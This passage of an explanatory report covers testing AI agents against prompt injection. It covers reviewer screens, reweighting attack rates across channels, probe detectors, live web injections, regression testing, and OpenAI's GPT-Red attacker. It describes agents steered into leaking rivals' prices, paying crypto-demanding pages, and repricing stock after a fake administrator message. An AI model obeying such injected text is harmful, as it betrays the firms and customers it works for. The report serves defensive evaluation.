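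The reply is partly right, because the short description was a bad screen and replacing it halved the number of harmful approvals. But even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, even though every second request was harmful and the study was too short for them to get bored. The better screen also took about 17 seconds longer per decision, which would add 17 minutes to each buyer's day at 60 messages. After a few weeks, a buyer might read it no more closely than the old one.

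Designers can also ask less of the operator. Zhong's team built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, lets the agent undo its own mistakes, and asks permission only for sensitive access. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents corrected themselves in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The file system cannot undo a leak, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. The pump maker could hold outgoing mail for a while, but it could not take back a price after a rival had read it.

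The firm would do better to let the gateway block rivals' prices and send the buyers only the cases that need their knowledge, such as a change of address. That would cut their 60 decisions a day to a handful. *Approve What, Exactly?* adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The firm would also have to maintain the buyers' ability to judge these cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it. They recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation of staff and training to recognise fatigue. They base these proposals on older research on automation, and give no trial showing how much each would raise the hit rate of people supervising agents.

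When a screen states consequences, the operator may trust the summary and stop checking the evidence. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with summaries that are deliberately wrong or incomplete. The pump maker could put a few into its next trial. For example, a summary could say that a draft contains only the supplier's own prices when the draft's last line quotes a rival's, and the pump maker could count how many buyers read as far as that line.

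## Whether results transfer to other conditions

Suppose the pump maker's sister company, which makes compressors, wants its own purchasing agent. In the trial, 10 percent of attacks steered the agent and 0.7 percent ended in a leaked price, and the sister company's managers ask whether they can expect the same. Their agent would run on a cheaper model inside different software. It would visit suppliers' websites as well as read email, and their main competitor could spend far more than the trial's attackers did.

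*Transfer* is the degree to which a result found under one set of conditions holds under another. Results may have to transfer to different models, agent software and tools, tasks and channels, and attackers. Each kind of transfer needs its own evidence, because a result that still holds when the model changes may not hold when the software changes.

### Changing the mix of channels

Testers can sometimes correct for a different mix of channels with arithmetic alone. Say attacks succeed 1 percent of the time by email and 6 percent of the time through web pages, and the testers sent 80 percent of their attacks by email. They would report a rate of

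0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%.

If only 30 percent of the attacks in service arrive by email, the same agent has a rate there of

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.5%.

In general,

field rate = Σ *q*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ,

where *q*ᵢ is the share of attacks in service that fall under condition *i*, *r*ᵢ is the rate the testers measured under that condition, and the sum covers every condition. Statisticians call this reweighting. It works only if the report gives the rate for each channel, so a firm that publishes the 2 percent alone leaves its sister company nothing to reweight.

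An attacker who can choose the channel and knows which is weaker will always use web pages and succeed 6 percent of the time. No mix of the two channels gives a higher rate, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the two. A firm that doesn't know its future mix can therefore claim that attacks will succeed at most 6 percent of the time, provided that both measured rates hold in deployment.

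The corrected figure is less precise than the original. In a trial of 1,000 independent attempts, 800 by email and 200 through web pages, the original 2 percent has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. The corrected 4.5 percent has a margin of about 2.3 points, because most of that figure comes from the 200 attempts through web pages. Testers who expect the mix to change should give the rarer channels a larger share of the attempts than they have in the current mix.

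The weights have to be shares of attacks. An agent may face most of its attacks on the web even if 95 percent of what it reads is email, and a firm with no record of past attacks can only guess at the split. The formula also needs a measured rate for every condition that occurs in use. If a tenth of attacks arrive in PDF catalogues that nobody tested, and the rest split 30/70 as before, the tested channels contribute about 4 percentage points and the catalogues could add anything from 0 to 10. The field rate is then somewhere between 4 and 14 percent.

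Even with the right weights, the formula fails if the rate within a channel changes. For example, the testers may have written short enquiries while real suppliers send long threads with attachments, and both count as email. Testers can split email into finer categories, but each category then has fewer attempts. The formula also doesn't cover attacks that combine channels, such as an email that gets the agent to open a web page. The success rate of these attacks could be higher than that of either channel alone.

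### Detectors in unfamiliar applications

A safeguard can also become less effective when a firm applies it to a new kind of work. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a score from a model's internal activations. The probes screen whatever an agent's tools return and pass suspicious items to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes for six open models on AgentDojo's simulated applications, then compared the probes' results on applications included in training with those on applications left out.

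Ordinary probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on AUROC, the standard measure, which is the chance that a detector rates a random attack above a random harmless case. But a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The harmless cases in the standard test came from other points in the conversation, so a detector could score well by picking up on that difference in position.

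Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection. The typical ordinary probe wrongly flagged 80 percent of these harmless cases. Adding matched cases to the training data, along with harmless text formatted like an attack, cut that rate to 17 percent.

In unfamiliar applications, the retrained probes still raised few false alarms but missed more attacks. At the default threshold, the typical probe caught 58 percent of attacks written as plain text, down from 96 percent in familiar applications. When compared at the same false alarm rate, retraining clearly helped on two of the six models, made little difference on a third and slightly hurt on two others. Every probe was weak on the sixth.

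The threshold, the score above which a detector raises an alarm, did not always transfer to a new application. Kale and Vishwanath built a filter that reads only the text. It caught 87 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent when its threshold was set on the new application's own harmless traffic, but only 38 percent with the threshold from the old applications. The probe did better with the old threshold, catching 82 percent, than with a new one, which caught 74 percent.

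If the sister company buys a text filter, it should therefore reset the threshold on its own mail. It can do this without examples of attacks, by running the filter on a few weeks of ordinary correspondence and picking the score that flags 1 percent of it. At 400 incoming emails a day, about four would then need a second check. The percentages above are probably optimistic, though, because they come from one benchmark and nobody adapted the attacks to the detectors.

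### Changing the model

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a comparison of models by the network equipment company Cisco, shows how much a ranking can depend on the test. Conley and Chang attacked 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in two ways. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, and they made 6,986 attacks across all the models in 1,456 conversations where the attacker could adapt after each reply. Depending on the model, the success rate ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent for single prompts and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent in conversations.

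The two tests ranked the models differently. The table combines figures from Conley and Chang with others from SC Media's account of the study.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
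| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro was the weakest of the 15 models against single prompts, but it resisted attacks in conversation better than Gemini 3 Pro or Grok. Whether Nova Micro or Gemini is safer therefore depends on the share of attacks that are conversations. By the reweighting formula, their attack success rates are equal when that share is about 52 percent, and Nova Micro's rate is lower when it is higher.

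Nova Micro's improvement also suggests that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker can always open a conversation with a prompt that would have worked alone, so extra turns shouldn't lower the success rate. The conversations probably used different attacks, or counted them differently. Conley and Chang present the study as a comparison and do not claim to have isolated a cause.

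Small differences in the conversation results may be due to chance. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, at 7.9 percent, but with an average of about 470 attacks per model, it can't be reliably distinguished from Claude Opus 4.5 at 11.2 percent. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, so that the model works through a problem before answering, cut its conversation rate from 88.3 to 43.5 percent, a difference far too large to be chance. A firm that buys an agent may not know whether its vendor has reasoning switched on.

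The sister company can't assume that reasoning would help as much on another model. Zou and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful attacks from their competition, the attacks worked 35 percent of the time on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30 percent of the time with it.

Conley and Chang tested the models alone, without a product's instructions, filters or tools. Their attackers wrote to the model directly, often to get it to produce hate speech or specialised advice, so most of the attacks were jailbreaks. The rates therefore don't show how often a supplier's email would steer a purchasing agent. The changed ranking is still a reason to be cautious about picking a model from a table of single-prompt scores, because a supplier can also reply to the agent.

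### Attacks that spread between models

Dziemian and colleagues tested transfer between models more directly by replaying 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models in the competition and two others. The replayed attacks worked 53 percent of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5.

Whether an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had broken. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 0 percent of the time and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 1 percent of the time, to the nearest point. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to beat a well-trained model exploits a weakness that many models share. But participants could move between models, so they may have already perfected some of the 44 attacks on easier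 models, which would produce the same pattern without a shared weakness.

Under either explanation, a team that develops its attacks on a weak model will learn little about a strong one. If the sister company's testers practise on a small free model to save money and their attacks then fail on the real agent, the failure mostly reflects the difference between the two models. Practising on the most resistant model they can afford should produce attacks that are more useful elsewhere.

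Some attacks also work in more than one scenario. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly identical wording and found one template that had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This shows that the template can work widely, but it doesn't establish a success rate. The group contained 63 attacks, and nine models in 21 scenarios make 189 combinations, so the sample shows success in at most a third of them. One participant contributed all 63, so the count may partly reflect how many scenarios that person chose to try.

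The techniques that worked best transferred less well. Only one ranked among the top three in more than one of the three settings (tool use, coding and computer use). The sister company can reuse a good template to look for weak spots, but a library of attacks on programming agents would be a poor test of an agent that buys valves.

### Changing the software around the model

A firm can also keep the model and change the agent framework, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. Nguyen and Husain compared two frameworks in their December 2025 test on a mock university system. Agents refused 52.3 percent of the prompts under AutoGen and 30.8 percent under CrewAI. The best and worst models differed less, refusing 46.2 and 38.5 percent.

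In AutoGen, an agent hands control and the whole conversation to a specialist agent, whereas in CrewAI a central agent keeps control and assigns subtasks. A specialist that receives the whole conversation might recognise a bad request more easily, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The percentages come from 34 and 20 refusals, out of 65 runs for each framework. If the runs were independent, the true gap could be anywhere from 5 to 38 percentage points. They were not fully independent, because each framework was tested with the same 13 prompts on each of five models. The gap between models is two runs out of 26, so a buyer can't conclude anything from it.

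Nguyen and Husain cite earlier work by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, which tested both frameworks with one model and found that most risks did not depend on the framework. Both findings can be true, because loosely written instructions and overly broad tool permissions are dangerous in any framework, but the share of attacks that exploit them can vary between frameworks. The sister company can therefore reuse the pump maker's list of weaknesses more safely than its attack success rates.

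How often a model follows an injection also depends on the format in which the software gives it a web page. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 injections from real web pages and tested them on 13 models that had to summarise the pages, giving each model each page in four formats. Models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs with plain text, 1.1 percent with text that kept the page's HTML markup, 1.1 percent with a snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2 percent with the raw server response. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that its owner had hidden a sentence from human readers, so the sentence looks like the rest of the article.

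Failed runs contributed to some of the lower rates. Long pages exceeded what some models could take in, and 20.3 percent of the HTML runs and 25.8 percent of the raw runs ended in errors. Excluding them raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4 percent, so errors alone probably don't explain the gap. But small models had the highest error rate across all formats, at 16.2 percent, and were the most likely to obey injected instructions, so a small model that could read longer pages might obey more often.

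### Changing one thing at a time

If the sister company changes the model, the framework and the channels together, and its rate differs from the pump maker's, it can't tell which change was responsible. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, October 2026) describes a method for this problem, drawn from a study of 14 models. The method uses an adaptive attacker and changes one variable at a time, so that testers can attribute a change in the rate to that variable.

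Isolating variables has a cost, because it can miss effects that appear only in combination. Suppose attacks steer the pump maker's agent 4 percent of the time. Switching only the model lowers the rate to 2 percent, and switching only the framework lowers it to 3. If the effects multiply, doing both should give

4% × (2/4) × (3/4) = 1.5%.

However, the new model may depend on warnings that the old framework adds to each email and the new framework leaves out. The rate for the new model and framework together could then be 9 percent, and testing either change alone would not have revealed it. Wei and colleagues found a combined effect of this kind when the most dangerous channel differed between OpenClaw and Nanobot. Testing every combination takes many runs, since three models, two frameworks and four channels make 24 combinations. The sister company only needs to test the combination it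 will use, plus enough single changes to explain a surprising result.

### Test attacks and live web pages

The attacks in laboratory tests differ from those now on the web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of them, and 99 percent simply told the model to drop its task and do something else.

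Only 13 of the injections aimed to steal data. More than half were attempts to disrupt, most of which asked for nonsense such as random numbers. Thousands of others came from site owners who wanted to protect their content from automated copying or catch bots that fill in forms. Most people who wrote the injections also seem to leave their text unchanged, whereas an adaptive attacker would revise it. Among the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already had an injection then.

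These injections are also rare, appearing on 9,676 pages in the crawl, or about one in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would meet one roughly every four months. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on known phrases and would miss pages that show an injection only to AI agents. Agents also don't choose pages at random. Injections were more common on less popular sites, and an attacker can make a page rank higher in searches for the part a buyer needs.

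Other reports from April 2026 suggest the threat is growing from a low base. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google counted 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one page Forcepoint found that only asked the model to credit a consultant and recommend his services, and another that gave complete instructions for a $5,000 payment. Forcepoint's researcher stressed that the harm grows with what the agent is allowed to do, so the payment page is no threat to an agent that can only summarise.

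Some live attacks work on capable agents. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler tested an agent that could browse and pay on a page that demands a small cryptocurrency payment. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that four of the 26 models tested (two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) made the payment. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in a second test, none of the models was fooled once the genuine site was supplied. The attacker's wallet had received some payments but none for the amount the page demanded, so there is no sign that an agent outside the tests had paid.

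The sister company could reweight by type of attacker as well as by channel. Suppose 99 percent of the injections its agent meets are crude and succeed 0.5 percent of the time, while 1 percent come from skilled attackers and succeed 20 percent of the time. The average success rate is about 0.7 percent, and skilled attackers cause nearly three in ten of the successes. They probably also cause more of the damage, since a competitor would ask for prices rather than random numbers. A test that used only attacks copied from the web would accurately measure the success rate of crude attacks but not of skilled ones.

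### Bounds and rankings

A laboratory rate is an upper bound on the field rate if every difference between the two settings made the laboratory easier for the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues claim that their competition's rates are upper bounds, but only for single-turn attacks. The rates are not an upper bound for a supplier who can write back, because the participants could not, and Cisco's results suggest that a conversation can have a large effect.

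An upper bound is safer to apply to other conditions when it depends on a rule in the software. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks by planting text in a ticket or log to trigger an unsafe action. With no protection, three small models took the unsafe action in 82.5 percent of 240 cases. Instructions and reminders to the model reduced this to between 18 and 26 percent, and a second model acting as judge reduced it to 10 percent. A gate that checked each change against a separate record of approvals stopped every unsafe action and allowed all approved changes.

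Shayoni and colleagues give an upper 95 percent bound of 1.58 percent for the gate. The 240 cases are 80 scenarios run on three models, so if the models tended to succeed or fail together, the bound could be as high as 4.6 percent. Both figures assume that the attacker can't alter the approval record, and this assumption matters more than either figure. If it holds, the gate should protect a new model about as well as an old one, because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. The pump maker's equivalent of the approval record is the phone number it keeps for each supplier. If the agent may update that number from an email, the assumption fails and neither bound applies.

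A laboratory result can also be a lower bound, in this case on how often a capable attacker can succeed. If testers find an attack that works 30 percent of the time on fresh attempts, an attacker with the same access can do at least that well by using it. The average success rate in deployment may be much lower if most real attackers are as crude as those on the web.

Laboratory conditions often help the attacker in some ways and the defender in others, so the measured rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the field rate. The comparison between two systems may still hold. If one model has the lower rate under every condition that occurs in service, it has the lower field rate for any mix of those conditions, because each term in the formula is smaller. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tool use and computer use. If each model has the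 lower rate under some conditions, as with Nova Micro and Gemini 3 Pro, the ranking depends on the mix.

The sister company can start by testing its agent with the 30 emails that steered the pump maker's agent. If a dozen of them work, it will know within an afternoon that its agent is vulnerable to attacks by email. If none work, its testers still have to write new ones, because Opus 4.5 resisted almost every attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, yet dozens of others succeeded against it.

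## Whether results survive a model update

The sister company knows its agent will differ from the one the pump maker tested. Within a few months, the pump maker's own agent will also differ from the tested one, though its version number may not have changed.

### What counts as a change

The system under test includes people and memory as well as software, so a change to any of them can make the trial's results out of date.

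| Change | Does a version number change? | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| The firm adopts a model with new weights | Yes | How often attacks steer the agent, and how its drafts read |
| The provider alters the model behind the same name | Often not | The same |
| The firm rewrites the system prompt or adds a tool | Only if the firm counts it | What the agent may do, and where attacks can enter |
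| The agent's memory grows | No | Which suppliers and claims the agent relies on |
| Someone adds or adjusts a filter | Sometimes | Which attacks reach the agent, and which honest emails it loses |
| The buyers get used to the agent | No | How many harmful drafts they stop |

A new model can resist more attacks and still leak more often if the leaks in its drafts are harder for the buyers to catch. A test of the agent alone would show only the improved resistance.

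A change can also weaken a safeguard that nobody touched. If the firm set its filter's threshold on short emails and then gives the agent a tool that opens 40-page catalogues, the threshold may not suit the longer documents. A newly published attack technique can raise the success rate even if the system hasn't changed since the firm tested it.

### Evidence that ages

Testers usually assume that their evidence holds until someone declares a change. Richard and colleagues call this assumption "evidence currency" and argue that agents weaken it. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found that existing regression practice follows declared software releases and has no method for setting a new baseline when a deployed system starts to behave differently but its configuration has not changed.

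In one scenario, an agent tracks the vessels around a naval task group from one watch to the next. The officer coming on duty inherits both the sensor reports and the agent's earlier inferences, with nothing to tell them apart. Those inferences influence what the agent does next, but they did not exist when testers examined it. Freezing the agent's memory would restore the tested configuration but remove the continuity the navy wanted. The pump maker has the same problem on a smaller scale, since some of its agent's notes about suppliers come from the suppliers themselves.

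Richard and colleagues worked from public documents and reasoned from the properties of agents, but ran no tests. Their review therefore shows a gap in published methods, which classified programmes may already have filled. It does not show that any particular system has failed.

They recommend that when tests can't settle a question, the remaining uncertainty should have defined expiry conditions and an assigned owner. They say little about how to set the conditions, and they list as an open question how large a change should prompt a retest, a return to an earlier version or retirement. For the pump maker, an expiry clause might state that the trial's result expires after six months, or earlier if the model, prompt, tools or filter changes, if a buyer joins or leaves, or if monitoring shows that the agent's decisions have shifted. The owner would be the senior manager who held the list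 of test accounts. The agent's builder would be a poor choice because he would have to report that the evidence for his own product had expired.

Richard and colleagues also describe ways to renew evidence without redoing all of it. A firm can freeze the parts of the agent that act and let only its memory adapt. It can write screening rules for which evidence stays valid after which updates, or agree in advance on a limited range of changes that need no new approval, as the US Food and Drug Administration allows for medical devices. Under such rules, a new email signature would leave all the pump maker's results valid. Adding a browsing tool would invalidate the results for the agent but not those for the mail gateway, provided the tool can't send anything that bypasses the gateway.

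Another option is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the system as tested, with its original model, settings and starting memory. The firm replays a sample of live inputs through the twin and compares its decisions with the live agent's. Because two runs of the same system can differ anyway, the firm also has to measure that difference, called the *variance floor*. If two runs of the twin reach different decisions on 8 percent of 1,000 emails, while the live agent and the twin differ on 12 percent, the gap is probably too large to be chance. Running the live agent with and without its memory would then show whether the memory is responsible. The replay has to use the database answers recorded at the time, since otherwise a price change would look like a change in the agent.

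### Testing for no worsening

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether anything has become worse. A small test seldom finds a statistically significant difference even when the system is worse, so finding none does not show that the system is as good as before.

Suppose 6 of 300 attacks succeeded against the old version and 9 of 300 succeed against the new one. Chance could easily explain this rise from 2 to 3 percent. But the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the increase is about 3.1 points, so the new version's rate could be about 5 percent, and we can't conclude from this test that the versions are equally secure.

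A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The testers choose a margin *Δ*, the largest worsening they would tolerate, and accept the new version only if the upper limit on the increase is below it. The number of attempts needed per version is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *Δ*²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.645 limits to 5 percent the chance of accepting a version that is worse by the full margin. The value 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance (the test's *power*) of accepting a version that hasn't changed. With a rate of 2 percent before and after and a margin of 2 points, this is

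6.18 × 0.0392 / 0.0004 ≈ 606

independent attempts on each version. If 12 of the 606 succeeded against the old version, the new one would pass with up to 15 successes and fail with 16.

Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of emails needed per version, to about 2,424. The number also rises when attempts are related. With a 2-point margin, the pump maker would need about 1,450 emails per version if it sent 15 from each account and results within an account were as alike as it assumed earlier (*ρ* = 0.1).

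A margin of 2 percentage points on a rate of 2 percent allows the rate to double. A firm that claims fewer than 3 leaks in 100 attempts could pass the comparison even if its new rate no longer meets that claim, so it also has to check the new rate against the claim.

Small losses can also accumulate over several updates. A version that is half a percentage point worse passes this test slightly more than half the time, and four such versions in a row would raise the rate from 2 to 4 percent. Richard and colleagues similarly warn that monitoring systems that keep updating their own baseline can miss a slow decline. The remedy for both is to compare each new version with its predecessor and with a fixed reference, such as the version the firm first approved.

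### The same attacks on both versions

Testers can often manage with fewer attempts by sending the same attacks to both versions. Only the attacks on which the results differ then carry information about the change. If a share *b* succeeds only against the new version and a share *c* only against the old one, the worsening is *b* − *c*, and when the two shares are equal the number of pairs needed is about

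*n* = 6.18 × (*b* + *c*) / *Δ*².

If two versions each failed on 2 percent of attacks and their results were unrelated, they would differ on 3.9 percent of attacks, and the formula would again give 606. But two versions of one system tend to fail on the same attacks. If they differ on only 2 percent, about 310 pairs are enough. The saving isn't guaranteed, because an unchanged agent may resist an email one day and obey it the next. Testers should run the old version twice on the same attacks to see how often this happens before they rely on a smaller test.

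The pairs must include attacks that failed the first time, so the replay needs all 300 of the pump maker's emails, not only the 30 that steered version 3.2. If only those 30 were sent to the next version and 18 worked, the new version would seem to have blocked 12. But some of the 30 probably succeeded by luck, and a second run against version 3.2 might also give 18. Replaying only past successes would also miss any email that failed against version 3.2 but works against the new version.

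The old results are enough for a paired comparison if the logs record what happened to each email. But to try newly written attacks on both versions, the firm needs access to the old one, which the provider may have retired.

### Attacks that have entered training

A replay also becomes less informative once the developer has trained on the attacks. Suppose 10 percent of 300 stored attacks steer the old model. The provider then trains the next model on 240 of them, and their success rate falls to 1 percent. The other 60 still succeed 10 percent of the time. The replay gives an overall rate of

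0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

The model appears more than three times as secure, but newly written attacks succeed as often as before. The pump maker can detect this by writing fresh attacks and sending them to both versions. If the stored attacks fail much more often on the new version and the fresh ones don't, the improvement is mostly limited to attacks the model was trained on.

Keeping a set private delays the problem but may not prevent it, since other people can think of the same attacks. OpenAI's researchers say they and another group independently discovered one class of attack at about the same time.

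An old set of attacks is still useful for detecting regressions. If an attack that had stopped working succeeds again after an update, something has broken, whether or not the developer trained on that attack. But a success rate near zero on an old set shouldn't count as evidence of how the system would fare against new attacks.

### How OpenAI built GPT-Red

OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, which produced several of the scores in the tables above, is the largest published example of training a model on attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it through *self-play*, in which an attacker and a group of defending models train against one another. A round goes as follows:

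1. The training software picks a task, a defending model, a goal for the attacker, and one place where the attack will go, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it in the light of the result.
3. It submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that alters something a real outsider couldn't control, and GPT-Red then earns no reward.
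4. The defender comes across the attack while doing its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the task.
6. The software adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks, much like the generators in the PIPETTE study. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to probe each one. An early version found attacks against one of nine models, and many of them failed when Wallace and colleagues tried them on the other eight. The final training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

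The researchers then used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which were not part of GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports success on 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. The paper calls the measure an average attack success rate, which differs from the share of scenarios where an attack succeeded unless each scenario counts once. Some of the gap arises because GPT-Red can practise on the defender. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and did much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

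In a live test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, from Andon Labs, talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. Its task was to get the agent to reprice an expensive item at $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the real agent by posing as an administrator in a message. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published. Three successes on one machine are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that attacks developed in a simulation can work on the real system. The pump maker's former employee would have the same advantage with a practice copy of the agent.

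GPT-Red also attacked a programming agent built on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten new scenarios where the goal was to steal data. GPT-5.5, attacking with the same tools, made similar progress on the easy scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

### What an attacker that trained the defender can prove

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The clearest gain was against attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, so that it treats an outsider's text as its own earlier thoughts. OpenAI's announcement reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, while the paper reports about 95 and 4 percent. GPT-5.1 is a suitable baseline because it predates this kind of training in both accounts. Earlier versions of GPT-Red contributed from GPT-5.2 onwards according to the paper, and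 from GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's general abilities are unaffected and that it doesn't refuse more legitimate requests.

A successful attack by GPT-Red is good evidence of a weakness. Its failures are weaker evidence of security, because GPT-5.6 was trained against the same attacker that is now testing it. Wallace and colleagues tried to allow for this by ranking GPT-Red's indirect attacks by success rate, training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and keeping the stronger half for testing. They also left one dataset from each area of work, and the whole area of agentic coding, out of training. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of attacks. The attacks were deliberately among the hardest, and scoring errors made 100 percent unreachable on some tests. Even so, these figures are better evidence of how the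 model handles new attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score on GPT-Red's direct injections.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked each model afresh in the competition's scenarios and could practise on that model. The success rate fell with each release and was below 4 percent for GPT-5.6. The scenarios were new, but the order of training favoured the defender, because GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A stricter test would continue training the attacker against the finished model and measure how much computing it needed before the success rate rose again.

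The results from other attackers depend on how old the attacks are. Once the researchers corrected one scoring error, GPT-5.6 had resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition. However, some of Gray Swan's 2026 attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets differ in more than age, but a firm that saw only the first result would have thought the problem solved. After each update, a firm therefore needs to test the model with some attacks from people or models that had no part in training it.

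GPT-Red's developers acknowledge that it had less training on attacks spread over several turns and on attacks through images. OpenAI's results therefore provide the least evidence about attacks from, for example, a supplier who writes back three times or sends a scanned catalogue.

### Rules for retesting and going back

The Department of Defense manual requires a programme's plan for a fielded system to include the criteria that will trigger new operational testing. The test strategy must name the measures that testers will evaluate again as the system acquires new sensors or data and as threats change, and it must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or surroundings. The manual doesn't give any numbers, so each programme decides how large a change requires new testing. Including threats is useful even for a firm outside the manual's scope, because a new attack technique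 can then prompt a test even if nobody has altered the system.

The manual also has testers support the ability to return a system to an earlier version, or to a safer mode, if its performance causes problems. Returning an agent to an earlier model leaves its memory unchanged, so if the newer model wrote a false note about a supplier, the older one will read it too. Restoring an old copy of the memory removes the note, but also everything useful the agent has learned since. To remove only the false note and whatever followed from it, the firm needs a record of where each note came from, and Richard and colleagues say that few deployed systems appear to keep one.

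Conley and Chang suggest holding a release for review if the success rate rises by more than 3 points for any of the three attack procedures or three types of content that had the highest rates. They also suggest a manual review if the rates for single prompts and for conversations differ by more than 15 points, a limit that would have flagged eight of the 15 models they tested.

The threshold is 3 points because that exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's single-prompt rate, 2.11 points. But the rule concerns the difference between two rates, and if the results were independent, the margin for a difference would be about 1.4 times as large, or 3 points. The rule also applies to subsets of the prompts, where the margins are wider still. For a procedure with 200 prompts and a success rate of 30 percent, chance alone would raise the measured rate by more than 3 points between versions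 about one time in four. Sending identical prompts to both versions would reduce these false alarms.

The limit is too loose at low leak rates. An agent that leaks in 0.7 percent of attacks could reach 3.7 percent without triggering a review. The pump maker should therefore set its own limit, based on the 3 percent in its claim.

### Keeping the tested version

A firm could avoid most retesting by refusing updates. Its test results would still describe the model in use, and it wouldn't take on a new model's unknown weaknesses. Newer models aren't always more resistant. In Cisco's tests, more attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 than against Opus 4.5, both in single prompts and over conversations.

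But a frozen model also keeps its known weaknesses while attackers learn about them. A firm that had stayed on GPT-5.1 would still be using a model that fell to the imitated-reasoning attack about 95 percent of the time, even though the technique had become public. Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models it hadn't trained against, and some earlier GPT-5 models fell to them nearly twice as often as later ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attackers that help the company find and patch flaws in its browser agent before criminals use them. Customers who refuse every change would miss such patches, and the memory and the buyers would still change.

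The sensible compromise is to freeze the tested version only while testing its successor. The new version can first run on copies of incoming mail without sending anything, then handle a tenth of the suppliers before taking over the rest.

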